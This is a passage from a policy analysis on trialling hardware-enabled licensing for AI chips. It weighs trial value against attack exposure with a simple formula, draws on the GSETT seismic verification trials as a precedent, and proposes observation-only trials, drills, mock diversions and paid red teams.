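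The update route is also a weakness, because the maker could sign the wrong code, as Nvidia did with its mining limiter. Petrie accepts that flaws in his blocks could stop legitimate use, but thinks chip designers can manage the risk with methods they already use for other components. That is plausible for a circuit whose cryptography takes only about 9,000 logic gates. His argument is less reassuring about requirements the designers never thought to write down, such as handling voltage dips in Soweto.

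It would therefore make sense to run the licensing protocol in firmware first and build it into circuits only after it had stopped changing. A firmware trial would test how well renewals and restarts work and whether licences last long enough. A red team would still need real chips to test how well the finished circuits resist tampering.

### Repairs that wait for the next generation

Even when nobody can repair a fault in installed chips, early deployment can help designers improve the next chip, but only if they learn of the fault while they can still change the design. If chips take three years to reach data centres after their design is fixed, a fault found in 2028 could be corrected at the earliest in chips that arrive in 2031.

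Designers also have to draw the right lesson from each fault. Van Schaik and colleagues describe a long series of SGX flaws that leaked data through parts of the processor that several programs share. Sanctum, an academic design, had proposed separating or clearing all of these parts, but Intel instead issued updates as researchers found each leak. Some processors that had escaped the early flaws later needed similar fixes. In Estonia, the researcher Paršovs found that the same or very similar identity card incidents had happened more than once, and he told the University of Tartu that officials were not investigating them sufficiently.

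Old chips would stay in use even if new ones had no faults. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, the chips installed today would provide only about 8% of the total in three years, even if nobody retired any. A government that mainly wanted to oversee most of the world's AI computing could probably tolerate a fault in that 8%.

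Growth in the total helps much less if the aim is to prevent one forbidden training run. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3 could do the same work again in 2031, no matter how many newer chips existed by then. If there were a known way to circumvent the controls on old chips, smugglers might even value them more than new ones.

The government's options also depend on the type of fault. If older chips wrongly refuse valid licences, the government can exempt them from licensing and rely on inspections instead. If the chips accept forged licences, the government can stop exporting that chip model and inspect the ones it can find, but those that smugglers have already hidden will keep running.

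## When is a limited deployment worth its exposure, and what form should it take?

A limited deployment is worth its exposure if the faults it helps to remove would have cost more than the attacks it makes possible. A simple formula puts both on the same scale:

net value = *qL*(*pdr* − *e*) − *K*

- *q* is the chance that a government will come to need the feature.
- *L* is the loss if the feature then fails.
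- *p* is the chance that the feature has a serious hidden fault.
- *d* is the chance that the trial reveals the fault.
- *r* is the chance that somebody then repairs it in time.
- *e* is the amount by which the trial raises the chance of a successful attack.
- *K* is the cost of the trial, including any harm to the companies that host it.

Without a trial, the expected loss from the hidden fault is *qLp*. The trial finds the fault and leads to a timely repair with probability *dr*, so it reduces that loss by *qLpdr*. It also adds *qLe* in expected losses from attacks. The government pays *K* whether or not it ever needs the feature.

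### Three kinds of fault

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that a government will need chip licensing and that a failure would then cost $1 billion, so *qL* is $300 million. Suppose also that the trial raises the chance of a successful attack by 5 percentage points, and leave *K* aside for now.

| Fault | *p* | *d* | *r* | *pdr* | *pdr* − *e* | Value before *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
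| Ordinary faults | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.384 | 0.334 | $100 million |
| Firmware circumvention, no attack testing | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.035 | −0.015 | −$4.5 million |
| Firmware circumvention, with attack testing | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.09 | $27 million |
| Flaw in fixed circuits | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −$9 million |

Ordinary faults are the bugs and operating failures that honest users run into, such as a spare chip that nobody registered. Finding them easily justifies the trial, because normal use reveals most of them and the maker can usually fix them.

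A trial meant to show how a feature can be circumvented is worthwhile only if somebody attacks the feature. Honest operators have no reason to look for a way round the licence, and a state that knows of one may save it for later. Paying skilled attackers raises *d* from 0.1 to 0.4 in the example, which turns a small loss into a gain.

A flaw in fixed circuits does not justify the trial even with attack testing, because nobody can repair the chips already installed. Even a trial certain to reveal the flaw would only break even, since 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.05.

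### How much depends on the exposure

Before costs, a trial is worthwhile whenever *e* is smaller than *pdr*. In the ordinary case, that means exposure below 38 percentage points, but in the circuit case it means exposure below 2. If *e* were 0.01, every row in the table would be positive, while at 0.15 only ordinary faults would justify the trial.

Nobody has measured *e* for an AI chip. It is probably small when attackers can already buy the chips and read the protocol, and larger when a trial reveals unreleased hardware or the verifier's hidden rules. An authority that can't tell whether *e* is closer to 1% or 10% should be wary of any case that depends on the answer, including the circuit case and the firmware case without attack testing in the table.

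The probability *q* that the government will need the feature matters only because the trial has a cost, *K*. A higher *q* increases the benefits and the exposure in the same proportion, so it can't justify a trial whose exposure outweighs its benefits. If the benefits are larger, a higher *q* can make the trial worth its cost. With attack testing, the firmware trial is worth $90 million before costs if the government is certain to need the feature. If the trial costs $20 million, *q* must be at least about 22% for it to break even.

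### What the formula omits

The most serious simplification is using the same loss, *L*, for faults and attacks. A wrongful refusal mainly wastes computing time, while a forged licence could free thousands of restricted chips. If an ordinary fault would cost $100 million and a successful attack $1 billion, the trial would save $38 million but add $50 million in exposure, before multiplying either by *q*. In the ordinary case, the trial is no longer worthwhile once an attack costs about 7.7 times as much as a fault.

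Finding a fault that laboratory tests would have found anyway should not count as a benefit of the trial, so *p* should be the chance that a fault remains after laboratory testing. In the ordinary case, with the other figures unchanged, a trial needs to raise the chance of finding the fault by only about 10 percentage points over other methods to justify its exposure. For firmware circumvention, it needs to raise it by about 14 points.

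"Repair" can be misleading too, since a government that learns of a flaw in the circuits can decide not to rely on them. If there were a 50% chance that it would switch to inspections in time, *r* would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 and *pdr* to 0.10, enough to justify the trial. The government would lose whatever the feature was supposed to make possible, such as extra exports, but it would avoid relying on a flawed feature. This benefit counts only if officials would change their plans after learning of the flaw.

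The formula also assigns no value to a trial that finds no problems. Such a result might help by justifying useful exports or an agreement, or it might do harm by persuading officials to trust a feature that nobody has seriously attacked.

### A precedent from the nuclear test ban

Seismologists faced a similar problem when they designed a network to detect secret nuclear tests. Seismic stations can detect underground explosions in other countries. In 1976, a disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share their data. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) notes that there was little or no political appetite for a comprehensive test ban when the group began.

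The group ran three large trials, GSETT-1 to GSETT-3, and its work became the basis of the 1996 treaty's verification system.

| Trial | Dates | Scale | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1 | October to December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Regular summaries of signals, sent to three data centres |
| GSETT-2 | April to June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Recordings of the signals themselves, and a fourth data centre |
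| GSETT-3 | January 1995 to February 2000 | 127 stations in 45 countries after a year | Continuous recordings, sent to a single data centre |

In GSETT-1, stations used the telecommunications network that weather services already shared to report details such as when a signal arrived and how strong it was. Two small experiments in 1980 and 1981 had suggested that this network could carry the messages. But the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) records that only 74% of them reached the data centres at first, and 83% after the centres asked for missing ones to be resent.

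The main cause was probably poor organisation. Some countries used the wrong message headers or announced too late that they were taking part. Telecommunications operators split long messages into pages, an old practice that caused failures in modern automatic receivers. The organisers had allowed two weeks to establish reliable links, but changes at the telecommunications centres took four to six weeks.

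About 96% of messages from Europe arrived, compared with 40% from Peru, so a trial confined to Europe would have looked like a success. Some analysts decided on their own not to report weak local signals they took for quarry blasts, although participants admitted they couldn't always tell such blasts from small earthquakes. A laboratory test of the network would have revealed little about these habits.

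Before GSETT-2, the group held another small communications experiment, which the Conference on Disarmament said helped sort out practical problems. In the full trial, fewer than 2% of messages had format errors, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). In 1984, about 5% had format errors or garbled characters. But about a fifth of the signals reported in GSETT-2 arrived late, and the data centres received more than 3,000 duplicate messages.

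A bigger problem was that the four centres often disagreed. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four. North and Stead's *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* explains that reconciling the results was so complicated that the experts came to prefer a single centre. This may be the most useful finding of the three trials, because it changed the system's basic design while that was still easy to do. An AI treaty under which each country ran its own verifier could lead to similar disagreements about which chips had passed.

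GSETT-3 tested the new design with a prototype centre in Virginia. *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), written at NORSAR, the Norwegian seismic institute, after the first year, says that finding participants was harder and slower than expected. Key equipment needed backups to reach the required reliability of at least 99%. The centre produced no bulletins for a week after a database failure in May 1995, but it still produced one every day after another failure in March 1997.

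The long trial also allowed the operators to try changes one at a time. North and Stead describe an experiment in 1996 in which two teams analysed the data independently and disagreed mainly about events near the limit of detection. In another, adding much more data from auxiliary stations improved the results only slightly. In 2000, analysts were still rejecting about half the events that the software proposed, because the operators had set it to be sensitive. A chip authority may also need people to review alarms long after the software works.

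The treaty's permanent data centre in Vienna took over in February 2000. The prototype kept running part-time so that engineers could test new software before installing it in Vienna.

The precedent has two important limits. First, the tests used data mainly from natural earthquakes, according to *The GSE Story* by Console (2025), who took part in the group's work. Earthquakes don't adapt to evade detection, so the trials involved little exposure and revealed little about cheating. Second, NORSAR still listed authentication and data security in 1996 as needing further development, and North and Stead's list of changes doesn't mention signing messages until July 2000. A chip authority could not add signatures so late, because attestation and licensing both depend on them.

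The work also took almost 24 years, from the group's creation to the handover to Vienna. AI chips change much faster than seismic stations, so a chip authority could copy the sequence of small and large trials but not the slow pace.

### Starting with observation

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* predicts that early deployments will provide data about security and reliability, so that designers can remove major flaws. In the path it outlines, thorough red-teaming comes later, once governments have begun to require the technology. The firmware case suggests that red-teaming should start earlier, because a trial without it would provide plenty of data about reliability but very little about security.

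For the host companies, the safest start is observation-only mode, with firmware that contains no instruction for slowing or stopping a chip. A coding mistake or stolen signing key then couldn't idle a host's machines through the licence, which keeps *K* low. The chips could renew weekly rather than monthly, giving 26 renewals per chip in six months instead of six.

Staff must also explain every refusal in the log. If 600 chips renewed weekly for six months and 0.5% of attempts ended in a logged refusal, staff would have 78 cases to investigate, few enough to trace each one to a cause.

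The authority should spread those 600 chips across about 60 combinations of site, firmware and signing server. The sites should include some with poor connections, one that is isolated, and a few that belong to resellers' customers. The difference between Europe and Peru in GSETT-1 shows how misleading convenient sites can be.

Before they consent, hosts should know what the software collects, what could go wrong and who would pay for any damage. The authority could reduce volunteer bias by paying companies that would otherwise refuse to take part. GSETT-3 similarly needed financial and technical support to bring in new countries.

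### Limiting what attackers gain

The trial should have its own signing key, and chips outside the trial should never accept licences signed with it. Someone who stole the key could then disrupt the trial but couldn't unlock chips in later deployments. Each chip's identity key is harder to confine to the trial because the factory may install it permanently, but the maker can give trial chips certificates that verifiers outside the trial reject.

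Changing from trial keys to production keys could go wrong, so the authority should rehearse the change on some of the chips, including some that have been offline for several weeks, before the trial ends.

Testing detection rules in the live system could expose them, because an operator who can see how the verifier reacts may work out its thresholds. The authority could instead apply the rules afterwards to recorded data on its own premises. It would then learn, without revealing the rules, how many honest hosts each one would have flagged.

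To learn how many cheats a rule would catch, the authority would need some hosts to break the rules by arrangement.

### Drills and mock diversions

Six months of normal use may never include an expired certificate or a long outage, so the authority should cause both on purpose. It could issue some trial certificates that expire in the second month. Engineers could switch off the signing service for an hour, then for a day, and finally for longer than the chips' grace period. They should announce the first drills so hosts can prepare, and run later ones unannounced, within limits the hosts have accepted.

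These drills should first run in observation-only mode, where a failure is only logged, because a failure during enforcement could stall a training job. Each drill should also continue until every affected chip has returned to normal, since restoring a service can be harder than switching it off, as Oculus found with its headsets.

Mock diversions would test whether the authority notices missing chips. With the host's consent, testers would move some chips to another site or disconnect them as a smuggler might. The staff who review alarms should not know which chips will move or when, because they would then look more carefully than usual and the trial would measure their best performance. A few senior officials would need to know, so that nobody called the police or cut off an innocent host's supply.

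Testers could move 29 chips, which is enough to support a claim of at least 90% detection if staff notice every one. The authority should count a diversion as detected only when somebody asks to see the chip, because an alarm that staff dismiss as a network fault would not stop a smuggler. The time between the move and the request matters too, because a smuggler may need only a few days to ship the chips abroad.

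Moving 29 of 600 chips would make diversion far more common in the trial than it probably is in reality, which might keep staff unusually alert. Spreading the moves over six months would help, as would mixing them with planned repairs and disconnections that look similar but are lawful. The authority could also send some alarms to two reviewers separately, much as GSETT-3 did with its two teams, to see how often the reviewers agree.

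### Paying people to attack it

The field trial needs to be accompanied by laboratory tests in which paid attackers can open, measure and damage the chips. The red teams that CNAS recommends should include attackers with physical access, because a smuggler would have it too.

Some teams should receive only what an operator would have, such as a working server and its software. Others should also get the design documents, which saves them months of work and partly makes up for real attackers having more time. Teams should run their attacks on separate machines so that they can't harm a host's customers.

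The formula gives a rough limit on how much it is worth spending on attackers. In the firmware case, raising *d* from 0.1 to 0.4 adds 0.105 to *pdr*, which is worth $31.5 million when *qL* is $300 million. The authority could spend up to that amount if the attackers' work created no further exposure, but they might leak what they learn, so the true limit is somewhat lower.

The authority should pay for partial results and documented failures as well as complete attacks, so that its report can describe which teams tried, what equipment they had and how long they spent.

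### Rules to fix before the results arrive

NORSAR concluded from the seismic tests that planners must design the evaluation before they develop the system, and that people who don't operate the system should do the evaluating. This is especially important for licensing, because officials who have promoted a feature may be tempted to explain away its failures, as British banks and the US Navy did.

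Disclosure rules should specify who learns of a flaw and when. The maker needs to know at once, and the hosts soon afterwards if the flaw puts them at risk. If an update can fix the flaw, the authority could publish the details after the repair or after a fixed period such as 90 days, whichever comes first. Disclosing a flaw in fixed circuits is harder, because a full description could help attackers for as long as the chips remain in use. The authority could withhold the method but name the affected chips and describe what an attacker could achieve, so that other governments don't unknowingly rely on a broken feature.

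Stopping rules matter most once the trial begins to enforce licences. The authority could agree to suspend enforcement if an unexplained refusal affected more than one site in a week, or if anyone forged a licence. Hosts should be able to switch enforcement off in an emergency without asking permission. The authority would record each use of the switch. These records would show how often operators want exemptions and why.

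Expansion should depend on criteria that everyone agreed on in advance. For example, the authority might require that staff have explained every refusal in the past three months and noticed at least 28 of 29 mock diversions, and that chips have recovered from every drill. Neither the absence of known attacks by outsiders nor the number of chips enrolled should count towards expansion.

The authority should commit to publishing the results even if the trial goes badly. Otherwise, outsiders would hear mainly about successful trials and overestimate how well the features work.

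### Comparing four ways to begin

An authority can stop at a laboratory red team, add an observation-only trial, enforce licences at a few sites, or require the feature on every chip. It makes sense to judge each option by what it adds to the one before.

The table applies the formula to ordinary faults, with *p* at 0.6 and *r* at 0.8. The values of *d* and *e* are again illustrative.

| Option | *d* | *e* | Added value of *pdr* − *e* | Main weakness |
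|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory red team only | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.182 | Misses how real sites and their staff behave |
| Observation-only trial | 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.124 | Gives operators little reason to cheat or ask for exemptions |
| Enforcement at a few sites | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.028 | Can stall the hosts' work |
| Fleet-wide use | 0.95 | 0.20 | −0.078 | Exposes everything before anyone has repaired it |

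A laboratory red team is the best way to begin. It costs little, reveals almost nothing to attackers, and may be better than a field trial at finding circumvention paths. If the team had a 35% chance of finding a firmware flaw and raised the risk of attack by only 1 percentage point, *pdr* − *e* would be about 0.11, compared with 0.09 in the earlier table for the field trial with attack testing, even though that trial has a slightly higher chance of finding the flaw.

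An observation-only trial adds the variety of real sites to what laboratory tests cover. Its value comes almost entirely from finding ordinary faults, so it would be a poor choice if laboratory tests had already found nearly all of them. Evidence from GSETT-1 suggests that laboratory tests would probably miss more than a few, at least among faults that depend on how organisations work together.

The gain from enforcement at a few sites is much smaller. An added value of 0.028 is worth $8.4 million when *qL* is $300 million, and the hosts' losses could easily exceed that. At $3 per GPU-hour, a day's stall on 16,384 chips wastes about $1.2 million, so about seven such days would use up the gain. This is a good reason to start with small jobs whose loss would do hosts little harm.

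But the formula probably undervalues enforcement, because officials who plan to make licensing compulsory need to know which exemptions operators will demand.

Fleet-wide use is a bad way to look for faults, even though it would reveal more of them than any trial. A wrongful refusal could affect every operator at once, and a way to circumvent the feature could spread before the authority noticed it. The feature's own benefits, rather than the chance to find faults, have to justify requiring it on every chip.

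The right starting point also differs by feature. For the attestation and location checks that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already runs, mock diversions and published error rates would add a lot of information for little extra risk. Firmware licensing should go through laboratory testing and a period of observation before it stops any working chip. Licensing built into the circuits should stay in the laboratory until the firmware version has settled.

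A government in a hurry could run the laboratory attacks and the observation-only trial at the same time. This would risk exposing a flawed version to attackers, but the maker could still replace the firmware before enforcement began. Skipping both would save a few months at most if the first serious fault then forced the government to suspend licensing on every chip.
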